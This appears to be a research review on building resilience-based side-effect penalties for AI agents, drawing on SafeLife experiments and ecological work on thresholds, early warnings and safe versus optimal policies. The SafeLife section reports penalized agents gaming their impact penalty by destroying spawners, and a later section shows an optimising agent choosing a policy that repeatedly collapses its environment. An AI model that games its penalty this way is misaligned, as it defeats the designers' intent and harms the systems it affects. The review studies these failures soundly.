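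An AI designer could use such a price to penalize an agent for each unit of resilience it uses up. A fixed price would be simple to apply but would work only for small changes. In the model lake, a small loss of distance from the initial 0.453 raises the exit probability at a rate of 0.108 per unit. At that rate, the loss of 0.288 under action B would raise the probability by 0.03, but the true increase is 0.18. The penalty for action B would therefore be a sixth of what it should be, and the error would be greatest for the actions that took the lake closest to its threshold. Walker and colleagues note that larger changes require adjusting the price as resilience changes.

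The threshold may also be uncertain. *The economics of resilience* (2018) reviews models in which managers can gradually learn where an unknown threshold lies, and others in which it moves at random. In both, the price has to average over possible thresholds as well as shocks.

### SafeLife and the difference between robust and fragile patterns

Trained agents have faced a related problem in SafeLife, a set of test environments in which patterns live, die and grow back by themselves. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases these environments on John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells stay as they are. Under these rules, some patterns stand still, some repeat in a cycle and some never settle.

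The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. In some levels it earns points for building living patterns on marked squares, and in others for removing red cells. The green patterns scattered among these targets have no effect on its reward, but they are fragile, so a careless agent tends to wreck them. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

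To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the grid run for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished, and do the same with a copy in which the agent never acted. For each type of cell, they calculate how often it occupied each square in each run, then measure the earth-mover distance between the two distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving one cell's worth of the distribution by d squares counts as tanh(d/5) units of work, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for a long distance. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

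A pattern that regrows after a disturbance therefore counts for little, since it looks much the same on average over the 1,000 steps, while one that never returns counts in full. The score can also reflect damage that has not yet happened when the agent stops. If the agent pushes aside a crate that was holding back a spawner, the green pattern behind the crate may still be intact, but the spawner then has 1,000 steps to disrupt it. Spawners provide shocks during the rollout, which the lake's rollout also needs to register action B. Without spawners, a weakened pattern that nothing disturbs scores the same as a sturdy one.

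Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and no penalty for side effects. They then added a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives averages over 100 levels, each played ten times. Performance and damage are fractions of their highest possible values.

| Task | λ | Performance | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
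|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, static grid | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | None present |
| Build, static grid | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | None present |
| Remove, static grid | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | None present |
| Remove, static grid | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | None present |
| Build, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Build, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
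| Remove, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Yellow patterns score about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them, because two random runs do not match exactly. The scores also vary widely between levels.

On static grids, the penalty reduced damage with a modest loss in performance. With spawners, it failed in the way that Krakovna and colleagues would have predicted for a starting-state baseline. In the removal task, the penalized agents did nine or ten times as much damage to the yellow patterns as the unpenalized ones. New yellow cells counted as deviations from the start, so an agent could reduce its penalty by destroying the spawners that made them. This wiped out the most resilient thing on the grid, since the yellow patterns could recover from almost anything except the loss of their spawners.

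One group of levels directly tests whether an agent can tell robust patterns from fragile ones. The agent only has to reach an exit, but green and yellow patterns block the way. The green ones oscillate in a fixed cycle and do not recover if the agent interrupts them. The yellow ones are chaotic and soon recover after it passes. The two disturbances look alike at the moment of contact, so an agent has to foresee the recovery to prefer the yellow route. The green route is easier for an agent that ignores side effects.

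The unpenalized agents reached the exit in 64% of attempts and scored 0.62 for damage to green patterns. The penalized agents reached it in 6.7% of attempts and scored 0.65 with λ at 0.1, and reached it in 3.4% and scored 0.75 with λ at 0.2. The penalty did not make the agents any safer, and it almost stopped them from reaching the exit, partly because they had no memory and easily got caught in loops in front of an obstacle.

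### Attainable utility on SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the attainable utility penalty to SafeLife, which has too many states to list a value for each in a table. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each of its observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect from each situation, which was enough to calculate the penalty.

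The number had no intended meaning and no connection with green cells. The table compares the resulting agents with PPO agents that had no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, static grid with few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove, static grid | About equal | About 75% of PPO's |
| Build, static grid with more green cells | Lower | 63% of PPO's |
| Build, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |

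An agent penalized for differences from the starting state did better on side effects than one using attainable utility in two of the three static tasks and about as well in the third, but it earned less reward in all three. In the task with spawners, the only one where the world kept changing without the agent, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically, so attainable utility had its clearest advantage there.

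Turner and colleagues suspected that wrecking a pattern reduces an agent's ability to achieve many goals at once, so measuring that ability for almost any one goal would detect the damage. This does not explain why agents did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, a result that surprised them. They also thought the penalty might help the agent learn its task, since it sometimes earned more reward with the penalty than without. When they raised the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

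These results are weaker evidence about resilience than about change in general. Turner and colleagues compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent, but did not run the grid for another 1,000 steps. They tested agents on the same levels used for training. They left the navigation levels, which offer a choice between robust and fragile patterns, for future work.

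In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained one agent only to avoid side effects. They trained a second agent to do the task and penalized it when its action probabilities differed from the first agent's. On three of four tasks, this worked roughly as well as subtracting SafeLife's own impact penalty from the reward. On the fourth, which was to remove cells from a changing grid, the agent trained with SafeLife's penalty caused little damage because it did very little, while the agents trained with SARL learned the task.

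The cautious agent could also guide agents in settings it had never seen. One trained on static grids worked about as well on changing grids as one trained there from scratch. This is encouraging for designers who cannot simulate every system an agent will affect. But the cautious agent learned from the same impact signal as before, and Miret and colleagues did not test it on the navigation levels either.

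### The search for a published resilience penalty

A short search in late 2026 found no published side-effect penalty based on ecological resilience, though it may have missed one. Several lines of work come close, but each lacks a different part of such a penalty.

Some researchers reward agents for resilience in the engineering sense. *Resilience-based post disaster recovery optimization for infrastructure system via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent to choose the order in which damaged equipment is repaired. Its reward for each repair is the gain in the system's working capacity divided by the time the repair takes. The agent learns to restore service quickly after a disaster, but its reward doesn't depend on how large a disaster the system could survive next time.

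*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) applies the idea to groups of agents whose interests partly conflict. The method records how the agents behave, ranks the recordings by a measure of the group's resilience, learns a reward function that agrees with the ranking, and trains agents on that reward. The agents are meant to produce resilience together, whereas a side-effect penalty would protect a system that is not mentioned in their task.

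*Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) uses resilience in the ecological sense. It searches for the intervention that, within practical limits, most improves a chosen measure of resilience, such as the distance to a tipping point. A designer could use the same calculation to find how much an agent's action reduces a system's resilience. The paper addresses managers who are trying to prevent a collapse and can be expected to look for its causes.

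*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) connects ecology with AI safety more explicitly, deriving three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. The indicators are for people who assess and govern AI, and would not be part of an agent's reward.

Kuhn and Wrzaczek's index may be the easiest to adapt. It already accounts for thresholds and future shocks, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A designer could subtract the index under the agent's policy from the index under the baseline and use the difference as a penalty. Someone would still have to specify how the resource grows, how often shocks strike and how much each one destroys.

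## Do real systems have thresholds, and can they be seen in time?

The calculations for the model lake and the Australian farmland relied on known thresholds, but an agent working on an unfamiliar system would not know its threshold. If most systems have no threshold and change more the harder people push them, a penalty for crossing thresholds will not apply to most systems, and the agent could do any amount of gradual damage to them without penalty. If thresholds exist but nobody can detect one before the system crosses it, the penalty will come too late.

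### Experiments on alternative stable states

An abrupt change in a record is weak evidence for a threshold. The system may respond steeply but continuously to a pressure, in which case relieving the pressure reverses the change along the same path. Or the system may be going through a long natural cycle. This seems to have happened in the northern Pacific, where apparent regime shifts looked like part of a regular pattern in longer records. Stronger evidence comes from showing that a system can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. Ecologists call these alternative stable states, and finding them usually takes an experiment.

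Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, collected 35 experiments of four kinds:

- Some researchers slowly raised a pressure until the system shifted, then lowered it to see whether the system shifted back at a different level.
- Some disturbed a system once, severely, and watched whether it recovered.
- Some started copies of a system from different states under the same conditions and watched whether they stayed different.
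- Some treated all the copies identically and watched whether chance alone sent them to different states.

Schröder and colleagues counted a state as stable only if it lasted at least one full lifespan of its longest-lived species, so that every original individual had been replaced. Otherwise, what looked like a stable state might be only one generation of survivors. In Paine's later experiments, for example, some mussels grew large while the sea stars were away. No new large mussels would replace them once the sea stars returned, so the beds would eventually revert.

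Fourteen of the 35 experiments were unsuitable as tests, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 showed that there were none. Alternative stable states appeared in 10 of the 12 laboratory experiments but only 3 of the 9 field experiments. If the setting made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The gap has several possible explanations. Laboratory communities are often artificial sets of a few species kept in constant conditions. Outdoors, the weather may disturb a system so often that it never settles in any state, or it may only make two states harder to detect. The laboratory experiments also used mostly microbes, plankton and insects, while the studies of mussels and fish were mostly done outdoors, so it is hard to tell whether the setting or the organisms caused the gap.

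The successful field experiments included Arctic salt marshes that geese had grazed heavily, and experimental ponds where snails and their predators settled into different food webs depending on their starting numbers. The ponds did this only at intermediate productivity. Similarly, with a loss rate b of 0.52, the model lake has two regimes only at inflows between about 0.02 and 0.07. A researcher who tested it only at 0.10 would conclude that it had no threshold.

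*Biogeomorphic feedback between plant growth and flooding causes alternative stable states* reports more recent evidence for thresholds, from an artificial stream where researchers repeatedly flooded and reseeded beds of alfalfa. The seedlings' survival depended on both their growth and the size of the flood, and the amount of vegetation fell into two distinct groups.

Only two of the 35 experiments covered whole ecosystems, both of them shallow lakes. One found no alternative state, and the other was not a suitable test. An agent's designer would most want this kind of evidence, but it is scarce because it takes so long to collect. Matos, Flores and colleagues (2020), in *Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands*, describe a proper test. Researchers would cut the rainfall on a plot in steps until the grass collapsed, then restore it in steps to see whether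 the grass came back at the same rainfall level. At each step they would have to wait for the grass to settle, which can take 10 to 20 years for perennial species. Their design has seven rainfall levels, so the experiment could last 70 to 140 years.

Researchers can look for thresholds more quickly by giving plots different amounts of rain at the same time, then imposing a severe drought and watching which plots recover. Hundreds of rainfall experiments already exist, but Matos and colleagues found that most had not made the drought extreme enough or had stopped measuring when it ended. The failure of these experiments to find thresholds is therefore not good evidence that grasslands have none.

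Systems that fluctuate naturally also need records long enough to show their normal fluctuations. The wetlands of the North American prairies shift between dry ground and open water as the climate moves through wet and dry periods that can last decades. Mushet, McKenna and McLean (2019), in *Alternative stable states in inherently unstable systems*, propose treating the whole cycle as one stable state, much as Holling considered doing for the budworm forest. A regime shift would then be a lasting change in the cycle, and someone with ten years of data could easily mistake an ordinary dry period for one.

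### Thresholds in pooled field data

Another approach is to combine many short studies. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) used 36 sets of results from 24 meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies. The sets contained 4,601 measurements of how an ecosystem responded to fertiliser, warming, fishing, the loss of species or some other pressure. Each response was the logarithm of a ratio, such as plant growth on treated land divided by growth on untreated land. Laboratory experiments were excluded.

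If many ecosystems cross thresholds as a pressure increases, their responses should be small at low pressure and a mix of small and very large at high pressure. Hillebrand and colleagues used three tests to look for this pattern.

| Test | Sets with a positive result |
|---|---|
| Do responses change as the pressure increases? | 23 of 36 |
| Does the spread of responses change? | 8 of 36 |
| Do responses fall into separate groups? | 0 of 36 |

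The spread changed in eight sets, but it shrank in two of them and grew only at the most extreme pressure in three. That left three sets that fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. In most of the other sets, responses grew gradually as the pressure rose and varied widely at every level. Even the weakest pressures sometimes changed an ecosystem more than fivefold.

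The zero in the table is weaker evidence against thresholds than it looks. Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on simulated data, some of which contained thresholds. Without noise, the tests distinguished the data with thresholds from the data without them. With moderate noise, the test for separate groups lost all its power, and the test for changes in spread became much weaker. Field data could therefore contain real thresholds and still give a negative result.

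In their reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) mainly argue that pooling hides thresholds that lie at different levels in different places. In the lake model, for example, lakes with b at 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60 turn turbid at inflows of about 0.074, 0.087 and 0.102. A survey of all three would find one turbid lake at an inflow of 0.08, two at 0.09 and three at 0.11. With hundreds of lakes and some measurement error, these steps would blur into a slope, even though each lake had flipped abruptly.

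Thresholds might also not show up because records are too short. The studies that Hillebrand and colleagues pooled rarely lasted more than tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Special feature: measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* (2021) points to sediment records, which cover much longer periods and contain several cases of ecosystems reorganising after their environment changed. But a reorganisation in a sediment core could also be a steep, continuous response. Hillebrand and colleagues had already objected that the idea of thresholds becomes untestable if researchers can always blame a negative result on too short a record.

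Both sides accept that some ecosystems have thresholds and that pooled data cannot locate them, but they disagree about what managers should do. Hillebrand and colleagues think a limit that nobody can locate is a poor basis for policy, and that waiting for a dramatic shift leads people to overlook the damage from small pressures. Lade and colleagues reply that knowing a threshold may exist makes people more careful, and cite an experiment in which members of Colombian fishing communities avoided a threshold once they knew there was one.

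An AI designer has reason to agree partly with each. A possible threshold is a good reason for caution, but a penalty needs a number. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* (2020) describes one attempt to estimate that number for the whole planet, which put the danger point somewhere between 30% and 90% of the original number of living individuals remaining. If the 30% figure is right, an agent could destroy more than half of them without reaching the danger point.

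Published examples are also a poor guide to how common thresholds are. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (Norberg, Blenckner, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes counting the cases that support a theory from estimating what proportion of all relevant cases support it. Journals more readily accept a clear example than a noisy negative result, so the list of published examples grows whether thresholds are common or rare. These cases, which include coral reefs, ocean ecosystems and changes between dry and moist climates, are a reason for a designer to take the possibility of a threshold seriously, but they do not justify assuming one in a system that nobody has studied.

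Some collapses may also be abrupt without a shift between two regimes. *How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* (2025) discusses work on species with similar heat tolerance. If many species in one place reach their limit at about the same temperature, a small amount of warming could eliminate most of them together, without any feedback. A penalty that depended on the existence of a second attractor would not apply, even though the loss would be sudden and severe.

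### The shallow lakes themselves

Shallow lakes are the standard example of alternative stable states. In *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, Scheffer (2001) describes the feedbacks that are supposed to maintain these states. Plants on the bottom shelter water fleas, hold the sediment in place and take up nutrients. Once the plants are gone, waves and feeding fish stir up the mud. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence for multiple stable states in fresh water and found that it came mainly from shallow lakes in temperate regions. Most of the studies they read lacked convincing evidence or suitable data.

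Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, tested the idea on 902 lakes with a mean depth of less than 3 metres, 780 of them in Denmark and the rest in the north-eastern United States. They compared nutrient levels in the water with levels of chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. According to the theory, lakes with between about 50 and 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre should be either clear or turbid, with nothing in between.

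In any one year, lakes with the same amount of phosphorus differ widely, which could reflect either two states or ordinary variation. Davidson and colleagues averaged data over several years to tell which. If each lake is in one of two states, averaging removes yearly noise and makes the two groups clearer, but a single line fits the lakes no better than before. If there is only one state, averaging brings the lakes closer to a single line. Simulations with and without two states produced the expected patterns.

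Averaging over more years moved the real lakes closer to a single line. Among the 99 lakes with long enough records, phosphorus accounted for 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83% in five-year averages, and no second group of lakes appeared. Records from restored lakes are consistent with this. When managers changed the fish population to clear the water but left nutrient levels high, the lakes usually became turbid again within 5 to 10 years, as if the clear state had been a temporary disturbance. When managers cut the nutrients, lakes generally improved gradually.

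This is strong evidence against two long-lasting states at the same phosphorus level. It is weaker evidence against brief ones, because simulated lakes that only occasionally entered an unstable second state gave almost the same results as lakes with a single state. The study also barely tests the model lake, which has more phosphorus in its water when turbid than when clear, even at the same inflow from the land. If algae simply follow the phosphorus in the water, clear and turbid model lakes would lie on one line too. To test the model, researchers would have to compare the phosphorus in each lake's water with the phosphorus flowing in, which Davidson and colleagues did not measure.

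Differences within a lake can also make a shift more gradual. Plants disappear first from the deepest parts, where light runs out first, and survive longer near the shore. A lake with a sloping bed may therefore lose its plants bit by bit, even if each patch has its own threshold.

The evidence suggests that the existence of a threshold should be established separately for each system. Schröder and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2005, and later studies have made it harder to defend presuming that systems generally have thresholds. For the many systems that respond gradually, an agent's penalty would still have to include state deviation or the value of what is lost.

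### Slowing down before a shift

An agent could avoid crossing a threshold if some measurable sign changed beforehand. The most studied sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches the point where its present regime disappears. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to physics, where researchers first noticed the effect in magnets.

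The model lake slows down in this way. Its return rate, the size of the eigenvalue λ, falls from 0.275 at an inflow of 0.05 to 0.096 at 0.07, and reaches zero where the clear state disappears.

Nobody has to disturb the lake to see this, because rain and wind do so all the time. If the lake recovers slowly, today's phosphorus level will still resemble yesterday's. The lag-one autocorrelation measures this resemblance as the correlation between each measurement and the next. For small random disturbances and measurements one unit of time apart, it is

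lag-one autocorrelation = e^λ

which is 0.76 at an inflow of 0.05 and 0.91 at 0.07. The variance rises too, because each disturbance is still fading when the next ones arrive:

variance = σ²/(2 × |λ|)

where σ is the strength of the disturbances. If σ stays the same, the variance at the higher inflow is 2.9 times as large. An observer could calculate both numbers from a series of phosphorus measurements without knowing the lake's equation.

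The table applies the same calculation to changes from earlier sections.

| Lake | Return rate | Autocorrelation | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.52, inflow 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.76 | 0.453 |
| b = 0.52, inflow 0.07 | 0.096 | 0.91 | 0.165 |
| b = 0.40, inflow 0.035 (outlet partly dammed) | 0.155 | 0.86 | 0.196 |
| b = 0.70, inflow 0.05 | 0.541 | 0.58 | No threshold |
| b = 0.70, inflow 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.94 | No threshold |

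The third row is encouraging. The dam did not change state deviation at all, but it raises autocorrelation because the lake now recovers more slowly.

The last two rows show why this sign is not enough on its own. Tripling the inflow of the lake with only one regime slows it down more than any other change in the table. An agent that took every rise in autocorrelation to mean a threshold was near would therefore think this lake was in the most danger, even though it is the only one that cannot tip. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite research showing that slowing down can precede smooth changes as well as catastrophic ones.

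### How long a record it takes

In a short record, chance variation can hide the difference between autocorrelations of 0.76 and 0.91. For large samples, the standard error of an autocorrelation r estimated from n measurements is about √((1 − r²)/n). With 20 measurements at each inflow, the expected difference of 0.15 is smaller than its own standard error of 0.17. The difference reaches twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, at about 108 measurements per inflow. If the unit of time were a month, that would mean nine years of records before the change in inflow and nine years after it, with the inflow steady in each period.

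Measuring more often barely helps, because the number of times the lake has drifted away and come back limits the estimate. Even a continuous record would need to last about 93 units of time at each inflow. Slow systems such as forests would need records far longer than most monitoring programmes have kept.

Variance also rises when disturbances become stronger, so a run of stormy years would look like a loss of resilience even if the lake recovered as quickly as ever.

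A single satellite image can replace part of a long record. As a landscape loses resilience, neighbouring patches become more alike and the differences across the whole area grow. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* (Nijp, Temme and colleagues, 2019) examines the use of these signals on real land. Soil, slope and human use also create patterns, which an observer may mistake for signs of lost resilience. The result also depends on how the observer defines the states, such as how many trees make a savannah a forest. In dry regions where plants help their close neighbours but take water from those farther away, the usual spatial signals fail, and the shape of the vegetation patches is probably a better guide.

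### Warnings in whole lakes

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from experiments in which researchers pushed a whole lake towards a shift. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to a lake over three years to reorganise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Statistical warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

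*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, published in 2017 by Michael Pace and colleagues, then tested whether a warning could come early enough to act on. The researchers slowly added nutrients to one lake while tracking signs such as variance and autocorrelation, having decided in advance what level would count as a warning. When the signs passed that level, they stopped adding nutrients, and the algae soon declined to about the level of a lake that had received none. In a third lake, where they kept adding nutrients, a large bloom developed.

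An agent could follow the same procedure, but these researchers had unusual advantages. They knew which change to expect and which variables to watch, measured those variables frequently, and controlled the cause, so they could stop it at once. The lake in the second experiment may have recovered quickly because the warning came before it reached a threshold, or because it had no threshold and changed in step with its nutrient supply. The warning prevented a bloom in either case, but it protected the lake from a shift that would have been hard to reverse only if there was a threshold.

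Ordinary monitoring has produced much poorer results. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested a range of warning methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few of the shifts that slowing down is supposed to precede, and different levels of the food web often changed in different ways. Most of the indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance. Methods that combined several variables did slightly better than those that used one, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data.

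Researchers have tried to improve on simple indicators by training neural networks on many simulated systems, some of which tip. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that such networks can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested a recent machine-learning model on the real lakes, it performed poorly. A network trained this way learns what shifts look like in its simulations, and the plankton records contained few shifts like those.

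*Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 methods for detecting warnings, 13 of them based on slowing down. Having so many methods makes it easier to find a warning in a record already known to end in a collapse, but that is a different task from deciding in advance whether a system is in danger.

In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings identified a related bias. Researchers often test a warning sign on historical records that they chose because a shift had occurred. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could tip only by chance, with no loss of resilience beforehand, and examined only the runs that tipped. Common indicators gave too many false alarms in these runs. A system that crosses a threshold by chance tends to drift in one direction on the way, and this drift resembles slowing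 down.

Even an unbiased test can mislead an agent that watches many systems, because most of them will be safe. Suppose 5% of 1,000 systems are approaching a threshold, and a test detects 80% of those but also raises a false alarm for 20% of the safe ones. It gives 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so only 17% of its warnings are correct. These rates are invented, but real ones would have to be far better before an agent could treat a warning as proof of danger.

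### Shifts that give no warning

Slowing down occurs when conditions change slowly and the present regime gradually weakens. Fang and colleagues distinguish tipping under these conditions from tipping caused by noise or by the rate of change, neither of which necessarily gives the same warning.

The model lake gives no warning before a storm washes in a dose of 0.5 and flips it. At an inflow of 0.05, the lake recovers from small disturbances as quickly the day before the storm as it did years earlier. Its autocorrelation would stay at 0.76, so an agent that waited for it to rise would still be waiting when the lake flipped. Sudden droughts can shift vegetation in the same way, and Nijp and colleagues note that spatial signals cannot predict those shifts either.

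Tipping caused by the rate of change happens when a system could adapt to new conditions if they arrived slowly, but falls behind when they arrive quickly. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which the critical rate is about 0.175. The temperature keeps up with the changing conditions at a rate of 0.16 but tips at 0.18, although the conditions end up the same in both cases. A designer who checked only the final conditions would therefore call both rates equally safe. With a little random noise, the temperature tips at 0.16 too.

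The signal can even reverse. In some models, a slow change narrows the basin of attraction without making it shallower. The system then recovers faster as it approaches the shift, and its variance and autocorrelation fall. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call this critical speeding up. An agent that took faster recovery as a sign of safety would become less careful as the basin narrowed.

Large landscapes raise another difficulty because each patch affects its neighbours. *Resilience of Alternative States in Spatially Extended Ecosystems* (van de Leemput, van Nes and Scheffer, 2015) simulates a harvested plant or animal that spreads along a strip of land and can be abundant or scarce in each place. It measures resilience as the area a local disaster, such as a fire, would have to clear before the scarce state took over the whole strip.

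On a short strip, resilience fell gradually as the harvest became heavier. On a long strip, the abundant state recovered from almost any local disaster as long as the maximum death rate from harvesting stayed below about 2.35, because plants or animals moved in from the surrounding land. Above that rate, a single cleared patch could spread until the whole strip collapsed. To restore it without reducing the harvest, managers would have had to repopulate more than 90% of the strip at once.

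An agent that measured only how large a disturbance the landscape could absorb would therefore see little change until shortly before the danger point. The speed of recovery gave an earlier sign, because cleared patches took longer to fill as the harvest increased. In this model, it was the more useful of the two measures to monitor, although Holling warned managers against concentrating on it.

### What an agent would need

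An agent could learn about a threshold from a model of the system, from long records, or by disturbing the system and watching it recover. Each method has drawbacks, and an agent would often have to combine them.

Of these methods, only a model can describe conditions the system has never experienced. It can show the effect of a storm larger than any on record, or distinguish a lake with two regimes from one that merely slows down. But someone has to know enough about the system to write the model, and a small error can greatly change the predicted threshold. With b at 0.60, the model lake flips at an inflow of 0.102, and with b at 0.52 it flips at 0.074. An agent that assumed b was 0.60 when it was actually 0.52 might raise the inflow to 0.09, believing it had left a margin, and flip the lake.

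Long records require fewer assumptions about how the system works, but changes take a long time to show up in them. If the agent raised the lake's inflow and then needed another hundred measurements to detect the loss of resilience, several large storms could arrive first. Long records are therefore more useful for judging whether a system was already fragile before the agent started. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating warning signs as evidence about changing resilience, not as predictions of when a system will collapse. This suits a penalty well, since an agent can try to avoid weakening a system without knowing when the shift would happen.

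A deliberate test is much faster. Suppose the agent adds a small dose of phosphorus, 0.03, to the lake and measures the level again after 4 units of time. At an inflow of 0.05, about 36% of the excess remains, and at 0.07, about 73%. One or two such tests could reveal what would otherwise take a hundred measurements to detect, as long as natural fluctuations are small compared with the dose.

However, the test is also a disturbance. If storm doses average 0.1, as before, then at the higher inflow a storm just after the test dose would have a 26% chance of tipping the lake, compared with 19% without the test. At the lower inflow, the chance rises only from 1.1% to 1.5%. The test therefore adds more risk to the less resilient lake, where testing matters most, and the agent cannot know beforehand which lake it has. People would have to decide whether to permit the test, and they might reasonably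 refuse for a unique lake or a working power grid.

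## How an optimising agent would respond to a resilience penalty

Even if the agent knows the lake's threshold and storms, so that its resilience penalty is accurate, it will choose whatever earns the most reward after the penalty. That may not be what the designer intended. People who manage fisheries, forests and lakes have long pursued similarly simple targets, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

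### Optimal, sustainable and safe

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) studies a Markov decision process with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, an agent that puts low pressure on the environment gets a modest reward with no risk of collapse. High pressure usually brings a larger reward, but with probability δ the environment collapses into the degraded state and the agent gets nothing. The agent never gets a reward in the degraded state. The environment recovers with probability ρ at each step under low pressure and never recovers under high pressure.

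The cautious policy always applies low pressure. The risky policy applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure while it recovers. Barfuss and colleagues judge policies in three ways:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward from any state.
- It is sustainable if every state it eventually visits is acceptable, meaning that the expected reward from there on, averaged per step, reaches a chosen minimum.
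- It is safe if every state it eventually visits is one that people have marked as safe, which here means only the prosperous state.

Suppose δ is 0.1, ρ is 0.2, and the rewards are 0.5 for low pressure and 1 for high pressure. Under the risky policy, the environment stays prosperous for ten steps on average and degraded for five, so it collapses about once every 15 steps. The agent spends two-thirds of its time in the prosperous state and earns 1 on nine-tenths of those steps, for an average of 0.6 per step. The cautious policy averages 0.5. Without discounting, the risky policy is therefore optimal, even though it makes the environment collapse repeatedly.

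The table varies the discount factor γ and the minimum acceptable reward. The risky policy is optimal in every row, and only the cautious policy is safe.

| γ | Minimum reward | Is the risky policy sustainable? | Is the cautious policy sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | No | Yes |

In the last row, the risky policy fails because its value from the degraded state is only 0.44. Barfuss and colleagues found that all eight combinations of optimal, sustainable and safe can occur, so none of the three properties guarantees another. Across the whole range of parameters, when the three standards led to different policies, the optimal policy was most often neither sustainable nor safe.

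Barfuss and colleagues suggest that soil-degrading farming may be such a case. They assume that the land takes about 100 years to collapse and 300 to recover. If the safe policy earns a reward of 0.5 and the risky one earns 1 while the land is prosperous, the risky policy averages only 0.25 without discounting. At γ = 0.97, however, its value from the prosperous state is 0.77, so an agent that discounts at this rate would choose it. The timescales are rough, and they offer the comparison only as an illustration.

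### What a collapse has to cost

A designer could subtract β from the agent's reward for every collapse. In the example without discounting, the risky policy's average reward is then 0.6 − β/15, so the agent becomes cautious only if β is above 1.5. At 1.4 it causes as many collapses as it would with no penalty, and at 1.6 it causes none. The exit penalty has the same effect here. Each step of high pressure adds 0.1 to the probability of collapse, so a penalty of 0.1β for each such step equals β per collapse on average.

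For other values, the agent becomes cautious when

β > r_high × (1 − δ)/δ − r_low × (1/δ + 1/ρ)

where r_high and r_low are the two rewards. With δ at 0.05 instead of 0.1, β has to exceed 6.5, and with δ at 0.01 it has to exceed 46.5. The rarer collapses are, the more high-reward steps the agent gets for each one. If a designer tested the agent where δ was 0.1 and settled on β = 2, the same agent would be reckless wherever δ was 0.05.

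This is a reason to set β from an estimate of what people lose in a collapse rather than by adjusting it until the agent behaves well in a test. If the estimated loss is equivalent to 20, an agent with β = 20 is cautious when δ is 0.05 and takes the risk when δ is 0.01, and both choices are right if the estimate is correct. People who think no gain could justify a collapse need a constraint instead. Barfuss and colleagues suggest looking for the policy with the highest reward among those that are safe and sustainable. This works in their model because low pressure carries no risk, but a lake that storms can tip whatever the agent does has no risk-free option.

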